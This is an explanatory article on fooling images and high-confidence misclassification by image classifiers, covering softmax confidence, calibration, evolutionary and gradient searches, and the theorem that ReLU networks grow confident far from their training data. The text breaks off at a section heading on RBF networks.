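# Fooling images and high-confidence predictions on unrecognizable inputs

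## What a classifier's confidence measures and two ways of misleading it

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) includes an image of red stitching on a white background. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labels it "baseball" with at least 99.6% confidence. According to the paper, someone who does not know the label would not recognize the image as anything in particular.

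Nguyen and colleagues used the name fooling images for inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence but that people cannot recognize as any of its classes. Networks much later than AlexNet, which dates from 2012, can also be fooled this way. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) produced fooling images for such networks out of pictures that are almost entirely black. Fooling images are related to the better-known adversarial examples, which are real photographs with changes too slight for people to notice. Understanding either one requires knowing what a classifier's confidence measures.

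### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grayscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Most experiments on fooling images use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, including 60,000 for training, and each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, such as airplanes, trucks and frogs, at 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly process these at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each.

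The network passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the last step applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The results are positive and add up to one. The largest is the classifier's confidence, and its class is the predicted label.

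If three classes have logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials of those logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of (10, 5, 0) have wider gaps, and the top probability rises to about 0.993.

The logits (−100, −105, −110) also give a top probability of 0.993, although there is next to no evidence for any of the three classes if a logit stands for the evidence in favour of a class. These are the previous logits with 110 subtracted from each, which multiplies every exponential by exp(−110), and this factor cancels in the division. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the confidence as 1 / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₘₐₓ), where zₘₐₓ is the largest logit, so it depends only on how far the other logits are below the largest. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in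 *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, likewise write of the logits that softmax "only considers their relative differences". Their appendix shows that, with C classes, confidence exceeds 1 − ε whenever the top logit beats the runner-up by more than log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1). For 1,000 classes and a target of 99%, this lead is about 11.5, whatever the level of the logits.

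An image can therefore raise confidence in a class in two ways, by raising that class's logit or by lowering the others, which shrinks the denominator. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) suspect that many fooling images lower the other logits. For example, if the logits start at (2, 1, 0) and the second and third fall to −3 and −4, the first class's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99 even though its own logit stays at 2.

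Real networks also lose information at this step. Liu and colleagues gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a street number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99. The two images were much easier to tell apart before softmax. The logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the street number, so the sum itself was about 59 times larger for the CIFAR-10 image. A network's logits can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar even when its confidence gives almost no sign of it, though one pair of images is little evidence of how often this happens.

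### Classes outside the closed set

Softmax has no output for "none of these". The nearest it can come is to give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and ordinary training doesn't teach the network to do that for strange inputs. Every training image carries one of the K labels, and training adjusts the network to give that label a high probability. Researchers call this the closed-set setting, in which the classes at test time are the same as the classes in training. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write what such a classifier estimates as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of label y given the image x and given that the right label is in the known set C. The condition y ∈ C is true for a photograph from ImageNet but false for a fooling image, so the 99% depends on a false assumption.

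Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones. Besides a label, the system needs a score for whether the input belongs to any known class, and it outputs "unknown" when that score falls below a threshold. A related field studies out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. This category is broader than unknown classes. It includes an animal outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it may also include a blurred photograph of a dog, where the class is known and only the image's appearance has changed. An OOD detector also scores inputs and uses a threshold to decide which to reject.

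The simplest score for either purpose is the confidence itself, and it remains the usual baseline. Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class. A threshold on confidence helped somewhat with photographs of unfamiliar things, but it did not deal with fooling images. It is hard to see how it could, since fooling images are defined partly by the high confidence they receive.

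A generative model might do better in principle. The classifiers described so far are discriminative models, which estimate p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. A generative model estimates p(x), or the joint probability p(x, y) of image and label. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images was based on this difference. A discriminative model only has to draw boundaries between classes, and the region on the "baseball" side of a boundary may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs. An image deep inside that region can get a high p(y|x) without resembling any of those photographs. A model that also estimated p(x) could lower its confidence in the label when the image was improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet in 2014 because the generative models of the time did not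 scale to it.

### Calibration on familiar images

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort a classifier's test predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. This average is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

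Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident on ordinary test images. The average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of an older five-layer design was close to its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant, which they fit on images held back from training. With a constant of 5, logits of (10, 5, 0) become (2, 1, 0), so the confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.67 and the predicted label stays the same.

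The overconfidence finding no longer holds for newer networks on ImageNet. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT and found them underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

Calibration is an average over images from a particular source, so it doesn't establish what happens on unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the training and test images come from the same source. When the source changes, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues applied it to EVA and then tested the model on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. At the worst level of damage, the scaled version's calibration error was 0.034 higher than the unscaled version's.

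Unlike those damaged photographs, a fooling image has no correct label, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong. Its confidence would have to be zero to match that accuracy, and softmax cannot output exactly zero. An ordinary calibration test would not reveal this problem, because images like these almost never occur among the test photographs. A classifier could therefore be perfectly calibrated on ImageNet and still label red stitching "baseball" with 99.6% confidence.

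### Fooling images and small perturbations

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" a year before the paper on fooling images. The researchers took an image x that the network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a wrong label they had chosen. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labels all the altered images printed in the paper "ostrich", though they look unchanged to a person.

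| | Fooling image | Small-perturbation adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Anything, for instance noise or a blank image | A real image that the classifier labels correctly |
| Constraint on the change | None | The change must be very small |
| What a person sees | None of the classifier's classes | The original image |
| What counts as the error | High confidence in any class | A label other than the original one |
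| What the classifier should do | Give low confidence or reject the input | Keep the original label |

The last row matters for anyone designing a defence. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow uses a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly with 60% confidence, then labels "gibbon" with 99% confidence after an invisible change. Refusing to classify the altered picture would be better than calling it a gibbon, but Goodfellow does not count that as a solution, because people can see that it is a panda and a spammer would still gain from messages that a filter declined to judge. Refusal is the correct answer for a fooling image, which has no correct class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call fooling images "rubbish class examples" and say that a classifier without a reject option should spread its probability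 almost evenly over the classes.

An adversarial example is close to a real image, pixel by pixel, while a fooling image is usually far from every real image. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes fooling images the more severe failure in some respects, because a perturbation corrupts an input that had real content, while a fooling image may never have had any. Researchers disagree about whether the two failures have a common cause.

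Fooling images are by definition unrecognizable to people, but the usual search for them doesn't test whether people recognize them. It only requires that the classifier give an image a high probability for some class, so a recognizable picture of a baseball would qualify. Nguyen and colleagues had in fact hoped for recognizable pictures. The claim that the results are unrecognizable is therefore empirical, and an experimenter can test it by showing people the images and asking what they see. The answers may depend on how the experimenter asks. Nguyen and colleagues concede that someone who already knows the label can often find a reason for it, such as the stitching in the "baseball" or a grid of buttons in an image labelled "remote control". Naming an image unprompted is also harder than choosing its label from a short list, so people could fail to name an image but still choose the correct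 label.

### How researchers search for misleading inputs and train against them

Gradient ascent on pixels uses the machinery that trains the network. In training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the weights move accordingly. To make a fooling image, the researcher freezes the weights, works out instead how a small change in each pixel would affect the probability of the chosen class, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. For an adversarial example the calculation is much the same, with a limit on how far the pixels may move. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step,

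x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the training error for the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error.

Evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. It keeps a population of images, changes them at random, runs the classifier on the results, and keeps the changed images that score higher than their predecessors. It needs many more queries than gradient methods, but it works on a classifier whose weights are secret. Gupta and colleagues use a simpler version with one image per class. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the confidence.

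Adversarial training teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed copies of the training images to mislead the network in its current state. They kept the original labels and gave errors on the copies the same weight as errors on the originals. On MNIST, this cut one network's error rate on such perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The method can't be applied directly to fooling images, because they have no original label to keep. The trainer has to choose a target for them, either low confidence in every class or an extra class for unrecognizable images, and also has to decide which of these images to include. Bendale and Boult object that no training set can include every possible unknown.

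## Evolved images given near-certain labels, from AlexNet to transformers

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images by evolutionary search against two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, misclassifies 0.94% of test digits. The copy of AlexNet included with the Caffe software package puts a wrong label first for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. More accurate networks existed in 2014, but they chose AlexNet because it was widely known and a trained copy was public, and they did not expect the newer networks to behave differently.

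### One champion image per class

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm evolves images towards a single goal, such as a high probability for "baseball", so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 1,000 separate runs. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which works on all the classes together. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its general form. The user picks some features, such as the height and weight of a robot, and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm keeps the best solution found so far for each cell, such as the fastest robot that is both tall and light. In the fooling experiments, each class is a cell, and an image's score for a class is the probability that the network gives that class.

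The search goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random images, run the network on each, and store the highest-scoring image for every class as that class's champion.
2. Pick one of the stored images at random and make a randomly altered copy.
3. Run the network on the copy, which gives a score for every class at once.
4. Make the copy the new champion of any class in which it beats the old one.
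5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the champions for "baseball", "starfish" and one kind of lizard score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and an altered copy of the baseball champion scores 0.20, 0.25 and 0.01 for the same classes. The copy scores lower than its parent for baseball, but it becomes the new starfish champion. Mouret and Clune call it goal switching when a solution to one problem turns out to be a good starting point for another. Goal switching saves computing time, but the fooling does not depend on it, since Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time.

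### Pixel values and pattern-producing networks

Step 2 requires a way to write an image down as something that can mutate. Nguyen and colleagues tried two.

The direct encoding is a list of pixel values. An ImageNet image here has 256 by 256 pixels with three values each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 in all. The values start as random noise. Each then has a 10% chance of changing whenever the image mutates, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Since each value changes independently of its neighbours, the images look like television static.

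The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that draws a picture. It takes the coordinates (x, y) of a pixel and outputs that pixel's brightness or colour, so running it on every pair of coordinates fills in the whole image. Each node applies a sine, a Gaussian (a bell-shaped bump), a sigmoid (a smooth step) or a linear function. These functions produce regular patterns. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so a picture that depends on x only through a Gaussian is symmetrical from left to right. The sine of y rises and falls repeatedly, which produces bands that repeat from top to bottom.

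Mutation changes the pixels indirectly, by changing the CPPN. It can alter the strength of a connection, change a node's function or add a node, and any of these may change large parts of the picture in a coordinated way. Every CPPN starts with no nodes between its inputs and outputs, so the first pictures are simple and later ones can be more complicated.

CPPNs can draw things that people recognize. On the website Picbreeder, visitors choose the CPPN pictures they like, and those pictures become the parents of the next generation. Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on some of the results, and its top label was often related to the name the visitor had given the picture. They had therefore hoped that their own search, which replaces the visitor's taste with the network's score, would also produce recognizable images.

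### Near certainty on MNIST, mixed results on ImageNet

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding produced images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence in under 50 generations. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% for both the direct and CPPN encodings. According to the paper, the directly encoded images are static that looks nothing like handwritten digits, and the CPPN images are also unrecognizable, though they contain more strokes.

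Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set of 60,000 images was small enough for the network to overfit, or learn the set's peculiarities. They tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs. The direct encoding did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and the search reached 99% or more for only 45 classes. CPPN images did far better, with a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

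The 99.99% confidence in the paper's abstract is therefore typical of MNIST but not of ImageNet. Many CPPN images reached it on ImageNet, but more than half of the classes ended below 99%. The abstract's example, static that AlexNet labels with near certainty, was rarer still, occurring for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

A median of 88.11% is nevertheless high for AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues ran the network on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and found a median confidence of 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for the photographs AlexNet classified correctly and 33.7% for the others. The comparison favours the fooling images somewhat, because the search kept the best of a very large number of attempts for each class, while nobody selected the photographs for their confidence. But it shows that a confidence threshold would help little. A threshold of 86.7% would reject half of the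 photographs that AlexNet gets right and still accept the CPPN images of more than half the classes.

### Colours, parts and repeated patterns

The patterns in the ImageNet images are related to their labels. Besides the stitching on the "baseball" and the buttons on the "remote control", the image labelled "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some images, among them a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a strawberry, resemble their class fairly well once the viewer knows the label. On MNIST, images labelled 1 tend to contain vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. These patterns recurred across 50 independent runs.

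Nguyen and colleagues explain this by how the search scores images. To score well, an image needs features that distinguish its class from the others, and if those features are enough, adding the rest of the object doesn't raise the score. Red stitching on white is rare outside photographs of baseballs, so it raises the probability of "baseball" even without a round outline.

Many CPPN images repeat one element many times. The repetition could be a by-product of the encoding, which uses periodic functions such as sine, or it could itself raise the network's confidence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. Its confidence fell slightly for many of the images. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object, because a network that had learned the structure of a remote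 control should give a lower score to an image with many extra buttons. The small drop also fits this reading, since the remaining copies were enough for most of the confidence even without the rest of the object.

Related classes often ended up with similar images. In one run, one type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another did so for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. The resemblance is partly due to common ancestry, since the highest-scoring image for one lizard can be a slightly altered copy of the highest-scoring image for another. Separate runs produced different images for the same classes, so there must be many different ways to fool AlexNet for each class.

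Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to evolve high-confidence images for. ImageNet has far more classes for them than for, say, cars, and classes 157 to 286 form a band of low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AlexNet was trained on more photographs of dogs and cats than of most things, so it may overfit less on them, in which case more data would make a network harder to fool. The second is that an image with generally dog-like features raises the logits of many breeds together, and the softmax divides the probability among them. If ten breeds have equal logits, none of them can get more than 10%. The network may then be just as mistaken about the image, but with the error spread over several labels. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, though adding up the probabilities of all the dog classes would be one way to do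 so.

### Transfer to networks that the search never used

The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tests whether an image fools only the network it evolved against, through some accident of that network's weights. The researchers used pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images against each network in a pair, then tested those images on the other.

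| | ImageNet pair | MNIST pair |
|---|---|---|
| Images evolved against each network | 1,000 | 300 |
| Both networks give the same first label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same first label, and both at 99% confidence or more | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Original network more confident, among images with the same label | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Two unrelated guesses among 1,000 classes would agree about 0.1% of the time, so 64.4% agreement is strong evidence that separately trained networks learn some of the same features. High confidence carried over much less often. The 6.1% figure is low partly because, in the main ImageNet experiment, the images for more than half of the classes did not reach 99% confidence even on the network they were evolved against. But the original network was nearly always more confident than the other, so the images also exploit details specific to its weights.

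Changing the design of the network reduced the agreement further. GoogLeNet, a deeper network with an ImageNet error rate of 31.3%, gave the same first label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's first label on 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, an interview with the three researchers, describes a less formal test. A colleague pointed a phone's image-recognition app at fooling images on a laptop screen, and the app also mislabelled them, despite the change of angle, lighting and network. The interview gives no count of the images that fooled the app.

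If images transfer this imperfectly, requiring several networks to agree might stop them. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and evolved images against the average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average probability of at least 90%. For the average to be that high, each network must have given at least 70%, so these images fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations. The researchers say in the NVIDIA interview that an ensemble does not help, which is a little too strong given that drop. A fairer test would also have used networks less alike than AlexNet and CaffeNet.

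### Single-colour images with a few altered pixels

The evolved images contain stitching, buttons and typical colours, so the networks are arguably responding to something real in them. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, asked whether an image without such features could also fool a network. They altered only a few pixels of single-colour images and called the results sparse fooling images.

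A simple case shows why a few pixels might be enough. Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, and let δᵢ be the weight of pixel i for the first class minus its weight for the second. The first logit then leads the second by

z₁ − z₂ = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to R for full brightness. For a black image the lead is zero and each class gets 50%. Someone who may light up k pixels should choose those with the largest positive δᵢ and set them to R, which makes the lead R times the sum of those k weights. A confidence of M requires a lead of ln(M/(1 − M)), or about 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. If brightness runs to 255, the k weights need to add up to only 0.0086 for 90% and 0.018 for 99%. Kumano and colleagues prove similar conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for one kind of kernel classifier.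 For deep networks they rely on experiments.

Their main search method is differential evolution. It keeps 500 candidates, each a list of positions and colours for k pixels. In every round, it makes new candidates by adding half the difference between two lists to a third, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it gets a higher confidence. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, they ran this for 3,000 rounds against VGG16, a convolutional network that, like AlexNet, slides small filters across the image.

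VGG16 labels a plain black image "cat" with 62% confidence and gives most other classes about 0%. Altering five pixels of the black image raised the average confidence to 99% for each of the ten classes. Altering one pixel gave an average of 98% or more for four of the classes, but only 7% for "car". Results varied more on other backgrounds and networks. With five altered pixels on blue, the average confidence was 0% for half of the classes. With five on black, ResNet-50 averaged 97% for "cat" but 0% for "car" and "dog". Kumano and colleagues attribute at least some of these failures to an incomplete search. When they used gradients and allowed more altered pixels, they obtained blue images that VGG16 labels "car". Their three CIFAR-10 networks were not especially accurate at their ordinary task, scoring 80% to 84%.

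They also proposed a cause in the network's design, max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so discards its exact position. Among networks for MNIST digits, those with max pooling were the easiest to fool, but results from two other designs weaken this evidence. A version without max pooling still reached 100% confidence for all ten digits on a black background and resisted mainly on grey and white ones. CapsNet never went much above 20%, but its confidence on real digits is also only about 20%.

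On ImageNet, almost all the five-pixel attempts against ResNet-50 failed, and those targeting dogs and cats again did worst. Kumano and colleagues suggest the softmax explanation for this too, because features that raise the score for "golden retriever" also raise the score for "collie". The attempts failed overall because five pixels are about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.01% of an ImageNet one, and because the search was limited to 500 rounds to save computing time. A much longer search, with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, produced a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labels "centipede" with 91% confidence.

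### The 2014 searches on newer networks

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues returned to ImageNet with AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer from 2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, here 16 pixels wide, and computes how each patch relates to every other. They first repeated the 2014 searches. On AlexNet, the median confidences were 90.8% for CPPN images and 25.9% for direct encoding, close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%. They then ran both searches for longer with a larger population.

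The paper's own search method, SPOOF, starts with a black image for each class and changes one random pixel at a time. The search ran for 50,000 steps per class.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.8% (93.4%) | 51.6% (87.0%) | 79.5% (93.9%) |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.2% (98.7%) | 81.8% (97.1%) | 92.4% (99.7%) |
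| Direct, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.9% (65.4%) | 28.7% (81.3%) | 95.1% (100%) |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.9% (99.1%) | 79.5% (96.4%) | 99.5% (100%) |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% (89.1%) | 98.0% (96.0%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Share of pixels changed by SPOOF | | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

Each cell gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, followed in brackets by the success rate, which is the share of classes that Gupta and colleagues count as fooled. A class can count as fooled even when confidence is low. For the direct encoding on AlexNet, 65.4% of classes count as fooled, although the median confidence is only 25.9%. The medians are therefore the better guide to whether these are fooling images in the strict sense.

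On all three networks, searches that use only the output probabilities can find unrecognizable images with high confidence for most ImageNet classes, which was the main conclusion of 2014. The difference between the two encodings doesn't hold up. With 50,000 queries per class, the direct encoding reached 99.9% on AlexNet, slightly above the CPPN images. On ViT-B/16 it was ahead even with the 2014 settings, and its 95.1% after 8,000 queries was higher than the CPPN result after 50,000. So Nguyen and colleagues had difficulty with static on AlexNet mostly because of how long and how well they searched. Their mutation rule may have contributed. If the chance of a change starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations, a mutation alters nearly 20,000 of the 196,608 numbers at the start but fewer than one on average after generation 15,000. The last quarter of the 2014 run would then have consisted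 largely of exact copies.

ResNet-50 was the most resistant network under three of the four evolutionary settings, and its CPPN median with the 2014 settings was 51.6%, well below AlexNet's. But SPOOF reached a median of 98.0% on it with the same number of queries per class as the extended evolutionary runs, so the evolutionary results did not show that better networks were outgrowing the problem. The starting image probably explains some of the difference. SPOOF took only modestly longer when Gupta and colleagues started it from white instead of black, but it did worst from random noise, which is where the direct encoding always begins.

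SPOOF's images also answer part of the question that Kumano and colleagues raised. For ResNet-50, SPOOF changed 1.25% of a 224-by-224 image, about 630 pixels, and left the rest black. That is far more than five or ten pixels, but they are scattered dots that form no stitching or buttons, so a network can be highly confident without any recognizable part of the object. Colours typical of the class could still play some role. On MNIST, SPOOF had to change a larger share, 21% of the pixels, to reach 99.7% on LeNet.

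Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF as far more efficient than the earlier attacks, and it did run much faster in most comparisons. On AlexNet it took 0.2 hours, compared with 1.9 for the extended direct search and 74 for the extended CPPN search. However, its query limit on ImageNet is 25 times that of the 2014 CPPN search. Mean confidence was 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, around 20 points below the medians, so a substantial minority of classes stayed far from certainty on these two convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%, and the attack worked on nearly every class. The median on that network had already passed 95% after 13,700 queries.

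The experiment included only one transformer, ViT-B/16, which differs from the other two networks in training as well as design, so the result doesn't show that transformers in general are easier to fool. All three are standard networks with publicly available weights, and none is a frontier system. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the state of the art, but it was five years old at the time. Gupta's and Nguyen's groups both also tried retraining networks with an extra class for fooling images, with mixed results.

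A more recent test, in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), used a larger convolutional network and started from photographs. The altered image had to stay at least a set distance from the original, whereas adversarial attacks usually set a maximum distance. Each step used the network's gradient to keep the original label, and if a step brought the image too close to the photograph, the procedure pushed it back out. In a test with photographs from ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, kept the original label at about 100% confidence at every distance. A smaller ResNet did the same on CIFAR-10.

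In Borji's pilot with five people, participants recognized 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The results for the most heavily altered images rest on only 12 judgements. Nobody tested the ImageNet pictures on people. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, still classified 33% of the most altered ones correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing, so some of them may not be fooling images in the strict sense. They also transferred less well than the CPPN images of 2014. A second convolutional network, VGG-16, kept the original label for about one in ten at a moderate distance and for none at the largest.

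## Random noise and the proof that confidence grows far from the data

The static in the 2014 fooling experiments came from long evolutionary searches. In an appendix to their paper of the same year, Goodfellow and colleagues tested static made without any search. They generated 10,000 images the size of an MNIST digit, drawing each of the 784 pixel values independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They ran several classifiers on the images and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

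| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The version in the second row estimates a separate probability for each digit, so all ten can be low at once, and this reduced errors by about a third. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. An RBF network responds only to inputs close to stored points. The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 noise images of the matching size.

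Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these results to linearity. If each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, doubling those values also doubles the gaps between the logits, apart from any constant terms. Inputs far from the training data therefore tend to get more extreme predictions than inputs near it.

The noise in this experiment is far from the data. The norm of an image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is its distance from a black image. The norm is close to √784, or 28, for the noise but only about 9 for an MNIST digit, because most of a digit's pixels are black. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, half of the noise values are negative and another 16% are above 1, and no image can have such values. The experiment therefore shows how these classifiers behave on arbitrary lists of numbers, which is not quite the same as how they behave on pictures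 of static.

### One gradient step towards a chosen class

The labels given to noise are very uneven. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors "5" and none of them "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled "frog", and five of the ten classes, including "airplane" and "truck", received none.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a noise image and added one step along the gradient of the target class's probability. This succeeded on every attempt for frogs and trucks and on 24.7% of attempts for airplanes, the hardest class, with an average of 75.3% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A failed attempt can be repeated with new noise, so an airplane takes about four attempts on average. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary algorithms of Nguyen and colleagues were "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)", and that the geometric patterns in the evolved images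 came from the search method and were not necessary for fooling a network.

Later work supports the second conclusion, since SPOOF fooled ImageNet networks with scattered dots. The charge of overkill is harder to accept without qualification. The one-step method needs the network's gradient, which evolution does not. Goodfellow and colleagues also used a looser standard for success, counting 50% confidence as enough and allowing pixel values outside the valid range. The evolved MNIST images produced confidence much closer to 100%.

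### The theorem on ReLU networks

Linearity directly explains the result for softmax regression, but deep networks are not linear. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks behave like linear models once the input is far enough from the training data. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs max(0, t). The proof covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, and max or average pooling.

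A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the rest of the calculation is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region with flat sides. With N hidden units there are at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it may be very large.

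Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α moves the scaled image αx along a straight ray that starts at the black image. The ray may pass through several regions. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

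In that last region the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is the list of pixel weights for class k in that region, vₖ · x is the weighted sum of the pixels, and aₖ is a constant. If class k has the largest weighted sum, its lead over another class l is

zₖ − zₗ = α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the lead over every other class eventually grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence tends to 1.

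Suppose there are two classes, the constants cancel, and the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. The confidence at distance d is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.5d)), which is 0.62 at a distance of 1, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20.

The proof's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the same region. If two classes did, the gap between their scores would stop growing, and they could keep sharing the probability however far the input moved from the data. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. If it did happen, the theorem would fail only for inputs in that region. Two classes with different weights can also tie exactly along particular directions, but a random direction has zero probability of being one of these, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x.

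Temperature scaling cannot remove the effect. Dividing the logits by 5 in the two-class example makes the lead grow by 0.1 per unit instead of 0.5, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at a distance of 50 instead of 10. The limit is still 1 for any fixed constant. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 far enough along the ray.

### Why an RBF network becomes uncertain

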